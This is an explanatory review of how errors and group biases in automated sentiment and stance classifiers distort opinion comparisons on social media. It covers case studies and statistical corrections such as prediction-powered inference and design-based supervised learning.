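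There are also good reasons to expect a real difference in tone between men and women. Men wrote more about Ukraine, Russia and Putin in the year of the invasion, while women posted more promotional tweets, which tend to be cheerful. The difference is smaller on equality topics, as expected if subject matter explains some of it. Party may explain some of the rest, because the keyword search also finds tweets that attack feminism, and the comparison of tone does not adjust for political group.

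Larrondo-Ureta and colleagues acknowledge that translation can damage irony and idioms and that the classifier may work better in some languages than others. They do not report comparing its sentiment labels with human labels for these tweets, so its error rates for male and female MEPs are unknown. Running the classifier on the original Spanish and Greek tweets would show how much translation had changed its labels.

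### Two sides of the Israel–Gaza war

Group membership is harder to determine in *Whose Side Are You On?* (Oded, 2026), a study of about 2.7 million Reddit comments posted between October 2023 and May 2025. A classifier inferred each comment's side from its text, labelling 440,587 comments pro-Israel and 407,135 pro-Palestinian and leaving the other 69% undefined. A RoBERTa model trained on tweets then scored the comments' sentiment.

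Comments on both sides were negative on average, and the pro-Palestinian ones were slightly more so. The difference had a Cohen's *d* of about 0.05, so the averages were a twentieth of a standard deviation apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pro-Palestinian comment is more negative than a random pro-Israel one 51.4% of the time. With almost 850,000 comments, this difference is still about 23 standard errors from zero if the comments are independent.

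A very small error gap could produce a *d* of 0.05. Suppose the model scores each comment −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A *d* of 0.05 is then a difference of 0.03, which the model could produce by scoring 3 in 100 comments one step too low on one side only. Oded sensibly treats the two sides as about equally negative, though the result doesn't prove that they are, because an error gap could also hide a real difference.

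Oded checked the stance classifier against 1,057 comments that one trained annotator had labelled. It mistook 12.9% of the pro-Israel comments for pro-Palestinian ones and 6.5% of the pro-Palestinian comments for pro-Israel ones. Such mistakes usually shrink the measured difference between groups, so Oded used the error rates to estimate the averages with correct labels. This correction made the reported gaps about 29% larger. The toxicity gap, for example, grew from 0.041 to 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oded treats the two values as the lower and upper bounds of the plausible difference.

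These bounds are too narrow because the correction assumes, as Oded acknowledges, that mistakes about a comment's side are unrelated to its tone. If the classifier tends to label angry comments pro-Palestinian when their side is unclear, the true gap could be below the lower bound.

The correction also covers only comments assigned to the opposite side. In the test set, 27% of comments took no side, and the share is probably much higher in the full collection. If the classifier wrongly assigned a side to a tenth of the neutral comments in the full collection, it would misclassify about 200,000 comments, or nearly a quarter of the two groups.

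Most importantly, the correction doesn't address errors in the sentiment, toxicity and emotion models. Oded reports no check of these models against human labels for the comments, and calls the toxicity and emotion scores proxies that cultural bias may affect differently for each group. Some of the largest toxicity gaps were on Palestinian identity, Zionism and antisemitism. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that another toxicity classifier raised more false alarms when people disclosed their ethnicity, so a similar fault is possible here, though nobody has shown it. A correction for wrongly assigned sides can't rule out that the differences are artefacts of automated labelling, although Oded suggests they are not because they survive it.

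### Basic income: new people or new opinions?

The average score of online comments can change because different people are commenting or because people have changed their minds. In *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse*, Kim, Veselovsky and Anderson (2025) tried to separate these two causes in 1.22 million Reddit comments on universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. A classifier scored each comment −1 (against), 0 (neutral) or 1 (supportive). The average fell between mid-2016 and early 2019, then almost completely recovered by mid-2022.

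The researchers sorted users into cohorts by the year of their first Reddit comment. The overall average stance in any quarter is the average of the cohorts' mean stances, weighted by each cohort's share of the comments. Suppose, for example, that early users write 80% of the comments, with an average stance of 0.4, and newcomers write 20%, with an average of 0.1. The overall average is 0.34. Three years later, each group writes half the comments and their averages have fallen to 0.3 and 0, so the overall average is 0.15. If only the shares had changed, it would be 0.25. If only the stances had changed, it would be 0.24. The change in who comments therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 fall, and the change in stance for the other 0.10.

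In the real data, changes in the cohorts' stances mattered far more than changes in their shares. When Kim and colleagues let only the shares vary, the result had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual trend and an average error of 0.048 per quarter. When they let only the stances vary, the correlation was 0.994 and the average error was 0.005. They reached the same conclusion when they grouped comments by subtopic, or by the forum's partisan leaning or affluence.

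However, a change within a cohort does not show that anyone changed their mind. The 340,000 authors wrote fewer than four comments each on average, so the members of the 2012 cohort who commented in 2019 may mostly be different people from those who commented in 2016. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, found this kind of turnover on a Reddit forum about Brexit. They divided 2015 to 2021 into 27 periods and found that 70.5% of users posted in only one, while fewer than 1% posted in three or more in a row. To show that individuals changed their minds, researchers have to follow the same accounts, but the few that stay active long enough are not typical.

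To check the stance classifier, one of Kim's co-authors labelled a sample of comments, 95 of which were about basic income. The classifier matched 61% of these labels, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Only 6 of its errors confused support with opposition. The rest involved the neutral label, and these errors normally flatten a trend without reversing it. They could create a false fall and recovery only if their frequency changed over time. The sample has about 11 comments per year, too few to detect such a change.

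The fall and recovery are therefore more believable than the finer details. Kim and colleagues also report that the difference in stance between new and old cohorts shrank from over 0.13 to less than 0.10 after 2020. The classifier could produce that change by itself if it began to score 3 or 4 in 100 of the newer users' comments one step too high.

The Brexit study illustrates two other traps in reported accuracy. An earlier study of the same forum had used a classifier trained on tweets, which turned out to agree with human labels on only about 25% of comments. Rizoiu and colleagues trained a new one that is 78.3% accurate. But 77.9% of the labelled texts favour neither side, so a tool that labelled every text "neither" would be almost as accurate. (Their finding about turnover depends only on who posted, so these errors don't affect it.)

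### Comparing Twitter with the polls

Many researchers have judged a sentiment figure by comparing it with opinion polls instead of human labels. In the most influential early attempt, *From Tweets to Polls* (2010), O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues used a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009. They selected tweets containing a keyword, divided the number with a positive word by the number with a negative word, and averaged this ratio over 15 days. For "jobs", the average correlated at 0.73 with Gallup's poll of economic confidence. For "obama", it correlated at 0.73 with approval of the president in 2009, but at −0.08 with his support in the 2008 election polls.

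The sentiment tool that O'Connor and colleagues used was crude and even counted the verb "will" as positive. They argued that such errors cancel out over many tweets. In a footnote, they made an exception for errors that correlate with something relevant to opinion, "for example, if certain demographics speak in dialects that are harder to analyze". Later audits found accuracy gaps of this kind.

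The paper contained other reasons for caution. Replacing "jobs" with "job" or "economy" reduced the correlation to 0.10 or less. The poll's own past values predicted economic confidence a month ahead better (0.804) than the tweets did (0.775), and combining the two gave only 0.810. Support for Obama even correlated at 0.74 with the number of tweets that mentioned his opponent, John McCain.

Some later comparisons were just as encouraging. *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter* (2016) reported that the happiness of tweets about Obama moved three months ahead of his approval rating. *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (2016) found that a Twitter measure of support for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump closely matched the polls. It treated the match as a possible warning that the polls shared Twitter's demographic problems, which is a fair point because agreement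 between two measures doesn't show that either is accurate.

Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, reproduced the "jobs" result almost exactly for 2008 and 2009, using a consumer survey from the University of Michigan. But the relationship between the tweets and the survey disappeared after 2011. When they sorted the tweets by subject, 27% were job advertisements and 12% were irrelevant, many of them about Steve Jobs. Neither analyzing the relevant tweets separately nor using newer sentiment tools restored the relationship. Small changes to the smoothing or the delay between tweets and survey could alter the result considerably. They found no evidence that the original correlation was more than chance.

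The Obama result weakened too. Pasek, McClain and colleagues (2020), in *Who's Tweeting About the President?*, compared 120 million tweets with the answers of 286,630 Gallup respondents between January 2009 and September 2014. After smoothing, the correlation was 0.67 for the whole period, but it averaged only 0.18 within single years and was negative in 28% of the possible one-year windows. Most of the agreement arose because both measures fell during Obama's presidency, and any two measures that decline over six years will correlate. An analyst would have learned almost nothing from the tweets about whether approval had risen since the spring.

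Pasek and colleagues then looked for groups whose approval followed the tweets more closely. Approval among people with postgraduate education correlated with Twitter sentiment at 0.81, and a weighted mixture of small groups reached 0.90. That mixture included Republicans without a high school diploma and people with advanced degrees who earned $36,000 to $48,000 a year. The researchers built it from a pool of 828 such groups and did not test it on new data, so some of the improvement may be luck. The match also does not show that these people wrote the tweets.

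*Harnessing sentiment analysis for political campaigns* (Gurung, 2025) reviews 57 studies published up to April 2025. The newer studies use more platforms and stronger models, and some compare their figures with election results. One study of YouTube comments predicted vote shares in Indonesia with an error of 6.92%. That figure means little unless it is compared with the error of ordinary polls in the same election, and a single result can't show whether a measure follows changes in opinion between elections. Gurung also warns that vocal minorities distort these figures.

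### Errors that cancel in the total

A close match with a poll doesn't show that the tool is accurate for each group. Suppose men and women each write half the posts about the tax plan, and every negative post comes from an opponent of the plan. The error rates here are invented.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 90% | |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 18% | |
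| Labelled negative by the tool | 37.0% | 43.2% | 40.1% |

The tool wrongly shows more opposition among women than among men, because it misses many of the men's complaints and mistakes some of the women's posts for complaints. A poll that found 40% opposition overall would match the tool's total without revealing this error.

The match also depends on who is posting. If men's share of the posts rises to 70%, the true share of negative posts rises from 40% to 42%, but the tool's figure falls from 40.1% to 38.9%. An analyst who had checked the total once and then trusted the trend would wrongly report a fall in the negative share.

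Errors in the tool can also cancel errors in the sample. If 50% of the people who post oppose the plan, compared with 40% of the public, a tool that detects four fifths of the negative posts and labels no others as negative will produce an estimate of 40%. Improving the tool would then move the estimate further from public opinion.

Correlation is an even weaker test because it ignores the level of both series. A tool that always finds half the negative posts, with no false alarms, would report 20% negative posts when the true share is 40%, yet its results would correlate perfectly with the truth.

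A more demanding comparison would check the tool's figures against the poll's separately for men, women, each age group and each party. The analyst would choose the keywords, smoothing and delay in advance, then test them on a later period. The sentiment figure should also predict the next poll better than the last poll does. O'Connor and colleagues' sentiment figure alone did not pass this last test, and few readers would have noticed that from a chart of two lines falling together.

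## Correcting the estimate and the tool

An analyst who knows a tool's error rates can work backwards from the observed share of negative posts to the true one. Solving the observed-share formula for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the tax example, the tool reported 38% negative posts for women and 34% for men. The correction removes the false difference:

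- Women: (38 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 40%
- Men: (34 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 40%

### Wrong and uncertain error rates

The correction needs separate error rates for each group. If the analyst had measured one detection rate for everyone, it would have been about 75%, and the formula would have given 43.1% for women and 36.9% for men. The false difference would have grown from 4 points to 6.2, because the formula divides every difference by 0.65.

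Outdated error rates can distort the corrected estimate in a similar way. Suppose that on the night of a televised debate, men's posts become more sarcastic and the tool's detection rate for their negative posts falls from 70% to 60%. The true share of negative posts is still 40%, but the share the tool reports falls from 34% to 30%. With the old rates, the formula converts 30% to 33.3%, so men seem to have become almost 7 points less negative. Without any correction, the false drop would have been 4 points. The analyst has to measure the rates again when the topic, the platform or the version of the tool changes.

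Even current rates are only estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the result. If *p* is the estimated true share and *V* is the square of a standard error, then approximately

*V*(true share) = [*V*(observed share) + *p*² × *V*(detection rate) + (1 − *p*)² × *V*(false alarm rate)] / (detection rate − false alarm rate)²

Suppose annotators label 500 posts by women and 500 by men, with 200 negative posts in each group, and the analyst applies the resulting error rates to 10,000 other posts from each group. The corrected figures are 40% ± 4.5 points for women and 40% ± 5.6 points for men. The corrected difference is 0 ± 7.2 points, while the uncorrected difference was 4 ± 1.3 points. The corrected estimate is much less precise, but its interval contains the true difference.

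The margin of error grows quickly as the tool gets worse. With a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 30%, the formula divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the observed share by ten. The formula can also give impossible results for rare feelings. If the tool labels 8% of men's posts negative and the estimated false alarm rate is 10%, the corrected share is −3%.

If the 500 hand-labelled posts are a random sample of the men's posts under study, the analyst can ignore the tool and report that 200 of 500, or 40%, are negative. The margin of error is ±4.3 points, smaller than the ±5.6 from the formula. Inverting the formula makes most sense when the error rates come from a separate set of posts, such as an earlier audit. When a random sample of the study's own posts is available, other methods make better use of it.

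### Prediction-powered inference

The simplest of these methods starts with the tool's figure and subtracts the tool's average error in the hand-labelled sample. Survey statisticians have long known the idea as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to medians, regressions and other quantities. For a share, it is

corrected share = tool's share in the other posts − (tool's share in the sample − annotators' share in the sample)

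Suppose the tool labels 34% of the 10,000 other posts by men as negative. In the sample of 500, the tool labels 170 posts (34%) as negative and the annotators label 200 (40%). The corrected share is 34 − (34 − 40), or 40%.

The tool helps because it can reveal that a sample is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose annotators label 43% of the sampled posts negative, while the tool labels 36% of the same posts negative and only 34% of the rest. The sample is probably more negative than the rest, so the formula lowers the estimate from 43% to 34 − (36 − 43), or 41%.

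The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*V*ₑ/*n* + *V*ₜ/*N*)

where *n* is the number of hand-labelled posts and *N* the number of others. *V*ₜ is the variance of the tool's labels (1 for negative, 0 for anything else), and *V*ₑ is the variance of the tool's label minus the annotators' label. In the example, the margin is ±3.8 points, compared with ±4.3 for the hand labels alone.

The method requires that the hand-labelled posts and the others come from the same population, and that the tool did not learn from the hand labels. It requires nothing of the tool itself, which may be biased in any direction. But a poor tool can make the margin wider than that of the hand labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by multiplying the tool's contribution by a weight λ:

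corrected share = annotators' share in the sample + λ × (tool's share in the other posts − tool's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the tool. The analyst estimates the best weight from the data. For the men's posts it is about 0.61, which reduces the margin to ±3.4 points. Without the tool, annotators would have to label about 790 posts to get the same margin.

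Many analysts want to use the same hand labels to train the tool and to correct it. This is risky because a tool usually does better on posts it was trained on, so its average error on those posts will understate its error on new ones. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) adapts the method to this case and gives more precise results than setting aside some of the labels for training.

### Design-based supervised learning

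Egami and colleagues instead correct the label of each post, which makes it easy to run a regression afterwards. Their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), has four steps:

1. Choose posts for hand-labelling at random, with a known probability π for each post.
2. Train a model *g* to predict the annotators' label from the tool's label and other information, such as the author's sex. Split the posts into groups, and make the predictions for each group with a model trained on the others.
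3. Give every post a corrected label.
4. Use the corrected labels in the regression in place of the tool's.

For a post without a hand label, the corrected label is the model's prediction *g*. For a post with a hand label *Y*, it is

*g* + (*Y* − *g*)/π

Suppose the annotators label 5% of the men's posts. About 18% of the posts that the tool did not label negative are truly negative, so *g* is 0.18 for these posts. If an annotator marks one of them negative, its corrected label is 0.18 + 0.82/0.05, or 16.58. If the annotator confirms that it isn't negative, the corrected label is 0.18 − 0.18/0.05, or −3.42. These values make no sense for a single post, but each hand-labelled post also represents 19 others, and the average over all the posts is right. The average would still be right, though less precise, if *g* were 0.5 for every post.

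The probability π can differ between posts. If a group writes only 5% of the posts, the analyst can have annotators label 20% of its posts and 2% of everyone else's, and the formula adjusts for the difference. The method fails if some posts had no chance of selection, or if someone picked posts by hand and the probabilities are unknown.

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 17 labelling tasks, using an older language model as the tool and 100 hand labels per task. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) of the estimated shares for three of the tasks.

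| Task | Tool's accuracy | Tool alone | Hand labels alone | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 points | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 points | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 points | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |

DSL improved on hand labels alone when the tool was fairly accurate, but only barely when the tool was poor. On the emotion task, the uncorrected tool had the smallest typical error because its mistakes largely cancelled out, but an analyst couldn't have known in advance that they would. Its 95% confidence intervals also contained the true value only 67% of the time, compared with 94% for DSL.

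*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning (DSL) with prediction-powered inference on four datasets, one of them for sentiment. Four tools, including DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled the outcome variable of a regression. On average, both methods came closer to the right coefficients than hand labels alone, and DSL came closest. However, on a misinformation dataset DSL did worse than hand labels alone, however many were used, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels.

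More recently, *LUCID* (2026) tested DSL on the steps of AI models' reasoning instead of social media posts. With 200 expert labels, DSL reduced the error in regression coefficients more than sevenfold compared with the expert labels alone, and it beat prediction-powered inference. The advantage disappeared at about 1,200 labels, and between roughly 2,900 and 17,000 the expert labels alone did slightly better. Allowing for the similarity of steps from the same problem tripled the standard errors. Posts by the same author raise the same issue, and correcting the labels does not remove it.

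### Modelling the errors in a regression

TeBlunthuis and colleagues model the tool's errors and the opinion together, using a method called maximum likelihood adjustment. It finds the true shares and error rates that make all the hand and tool labels most probable.

In the tax example, let *p* be the true negative share of men's posts, *d* the tool's detection rate for men and *f* its false alarm rate. A man's post that the annotators labelled negative and the tool missed has the probability *p*(1 − *d*). If the tool labelled a man's post negative and no annotator read it, the probability is

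*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

because the post may be a true case or a false alarm. This is the observed-share formula again, but here the hand labels help to estimate *p* directly as well as the error rates. A computer multiplies such terms over all the posts and searches for the values that make the product largest. With more variables, *p* becomes a regression equation.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four correction methods in simulations. They varied whether the tool measured the regression's outcome or an explanatory variable, and whether its errors were random or related to other variables. Only maximum likelihood adjustment worked in all four situations. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing hand labels several times with plausible values, failed only when the tool measured the outcome and its errors were related to an explanatory variable. Those conditions hold when an analyst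 compares men's and women's sentiment with a tool that is less accurate on men.

The method also works when sentiment is the explanatory variable, as in a study of whether angry posters are more likely to vote. The original version of DSL does not cover this case. But the analyst has to specify what the errors depend on. If the tool misreads young men in particular and the error model includes sex but not age, the correction can go wrong. DSL avoids this risk because its validity depends on the random sampling, not on a correct model of the errors.

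### When the annotators are wrong

All three methods treat the hand labels as correct. Suppose 40% of men's posts and 40% of women's posts are negative, but the annotators miss a tenth of the men's negative posts because they don't recognise the sarcasm. They will label only 36% of the men's posts negative, and each method will reproduce this false 4-point difference, however large the sample.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 texts in which two annotators tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts. Estimates from the tool's labels, from a single annotator's labels and from DSL using both annotators' votes all fell below the true regression coefficient of 1, by between 0.41 and 0.85, and none of their confidence intervals contained it. Yet DSL with the same faulty votes missed the overall share by less than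 1 point, so an analyst who checked only that total would not have noticed the problem.

Their remedy is to have a more trusted reader recheck a random part of the hand-labelled sample. The method uses the rechecked labels to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the result to correct the tool's. For example, crowdworkers might label 1,000 posts in African American English, and a panel of people who speak the dialect might recheck 250 of them. The panel has to recheck some posts on which the crowdworkers agreed, because they may all have mistaken the same banter for an insult.

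In the simulations, the new method removed the bias. Chew and Williams then tried it on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, using crowdworkers' judgements of whether each one was a personal attack. Standard DSL's estimate of a coefficient of −1.42 was off by 0.33, and the new method's was off by 0.01. Keeping the crowdworkers' labels reduced the typical error by about 15% compared with using only the rechecked ones. But the "truth" in this test came from other crowdworkers, so the result does not show that the method recovers what the writers meant, and the estimate will still be biased if the trusted readers are.

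*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) combines at least three imperfect tools instead of using hand labels. Analysts can estimate the tools' error rates from their pattern of agreement, provided that their errors are independent once the true label and measurable features of the text are taken into account. The error rates can therefore differ between dialects if the features capture dialect. But if three language models all misclassify the same friendly insults as real ones, their agreement will look like accuracy. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families with different instructions, and they provide a test of the independence assumption for analysts with more than three tools. For comparisons between groups, a few hundred hand labels by suitable readers are still safer.

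### Retraining the tool

Correcting the estimate gives better totals, but it doesn't fix the labels of individual posts. A support service that uses a tool to find people in distress needs those labels to be right, so it needs a better tool.

The obvious approach is to train a classifier on more posts by the group whose sentiment it gets wrong. For hotel reviews, training on reviews by the same sex often helped slightly, but doubling the total number of reviews helped more. If men leave their feelings out of their posts, a classifier cannot detect those feelings, however many examples it is trained on.

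Developers can also remove the training texts that seem to have biased a classifier. The Polish team reduced their classifier's political slant by deleting texts that named politicians, but they do not recommend this as a fix. Plisiecki (2025) gives some of the reasons in *Words, Vectors, and Feelings*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the audit. The deletion missed texts about Lech Kaczyński, a former president and the twin brother of the party leader Jarosław Kaczyński. The model may also have associated some names with emotions before the team trained it.

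Another option is to make errors on one group count for more during training. Normally, a classifier learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the annotators' labels. With weights, the total becomes

total loss = *w*₁ × loss on group 1 + *w*₂ × loss on group 2

A larger weight for men makes the classifier fit the labels of men's posts more closely, but sometimes makes it less accurate for women. It can also replace one kind of error with another. Suppose the men's detection rate rises from 70% to 78%, but their false alarm rate rises from 10% to 18%. The detection gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, but the tool now labels 42% of men's posts and 38% of women's posts negative. The false difference is still 4 points, now in the opposite direction. A developer therefore has to check both error rates after retraining.

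*A Comprehensive Approach to Bias Mitigation for Sentiment Analysis* (Venugopal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) added a penalty for biased predictions to the loss of a BERT classifier and reported less bias. The study is weak evidence about sentiment because its training labels were made from toxicity scores. A polite but bitter complaint about the tax plan counts as non-toxic, which stands in for positive sentiment. Penalties that push the predictions for all groups towards the same proportions can also erase real differences between them.

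### Hiding the words from the model

The compromise model for Polish texts uses semantic blinding and never receives the words themselves. It therefore can't learn to give a lower score to every post that names the minister Nowak. Plisiecki (2024) also tested the method on English texts in *Eradicating Social Biases in Sentiment Analysis using Semantic Blinding*.

Plisiecki pooled the results for names and sentences and estimated that blinding removed 78% of the original classifier's party and gender slant. The margin of error is about 40 percentage points, so it is fairly certain that blinding reduced the slant, but uncertain by how much.

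Blinding the model reduces its accuracy. On English sentences from news, fiction and other sources, the blinded model's positivity scores correlated with human ratings at 0.62, compared with 0.75 for a RoBERTa classifier and 0.46 for VADER. On Reddit comments, Plisiecki emphasises that the blinded model was only 5.7 points less accurate than RoBERTa, but most comments don't express a given emotion, so a model can miss many that do and still have high accuracy. The average detection rate for six emotions fell from 82% with RoBERTa to 61% with the blinded model, and for sadness from 80% to 49%. If both models had a false alarm rate of 5%, real differences in sadness between groups would appear two fifths smaller with the blinded model than with RoBERTa.

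The model also handles negation crudely. It scored "I am happy, and tall" at 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, but "I am happy, and not tall" at 0.43, the same as "I am not happy".

Blinding reduces mention bias but was not designed to reduce author bias, and might make it worse. If a group uses a swear word affectionately, an ordinary classifier can learn this from well-labelled examples, but a blinded model can't because it receives only the word's usual emotional value. That value can also be biased, since it comes from people's ratings or from another model trained on them.

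### Community texts and author details

Training a language model on texts from a community should help it with the community's idioms, but the choice of texts matters. In the Los Angeles study, Latimer's extra training on folk tales and oral histories narrowed its gaps only somewhat. Folk tales contain few of the jokes that people make on social media. Recent posts that community members have labeled for sentiment would be closer to the task, and the developer should set some aside to measure both error rates before and after training.

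A simpler method is to tell a language model who wrote the post, for example by adding "The author is a 70-year-old woman" to the instruction. In principle, this could help the model interpret an ambiguous phrase. But human annotators given such details did not generally get better at recognising the writer's emotion, and the model may base its label on the group instead of the text. If the model associates pensioners with opposition to a tax plan, it may label "The tax plan starts in April" negative when a pensioner wrote it and neutral when a student did. The analyst would then find an age difference created by the added detail.

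To test how author details affect the model, the analyst can run it on the same hand-labelled posts once without the details, once with the correct details and once with details assigned at random. The correct details should reduce the errors for each group. If describing randomly chosen authors as pensioners raises the share of posts rated negative by 3 percentage points, the model is reacting to the description, and the analyst should leave it out.

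### Correct, replace or withhold

Correction is usually the better choice for an opinion figure, because it works even when the tool is biased and its margin of error includes the uncertainty about the tool's errors. It requires a random sample of posts from each group, labelled by readers who understand them. In the tax example, measuring the difference between men and women to within 4 points takes about 1,150 hand-labelled posts from each sex without the tool, and about 640 with the tool and the best weights.

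A more accurate tool reduces that number further. With a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 3% for both sexes, about 175 posts from each would be enough. Replacing the tool is worthwhile if a small test finds one that is much more accurate on every group, and necessary if someone will act on the individual labels. If the correction hardly narrows the margin compared with the hand labels alone, the analyst may as well drop the tool and report the hand-labelled sample.

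When nobody can label a suitable sample, perhaps because the platform has deleted the posts, the analyst can estimate the true share of negative posts using a plausible range of error rates. If the tool labels 34% of men's posts negative, with a detection rate between 60% and 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the true share is between 34% and 48%. That range may be enough to show that most men's posts are not negative, but if the women's share is 40%, it doesn't show whether the men's share is higher or lower. In that case, the analyst should publish the range without the comparison.

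Researchers should also publish both versions of the comparison, or neither, if its direction depends on who labelled the posts. For example, outside readers might label 36% of men's posts negative while the men themselves label 44% negative, with outside readers and the women themselves both labelling 40% of women's posts negative. Collecting more posts would not settle which sex is more negative.
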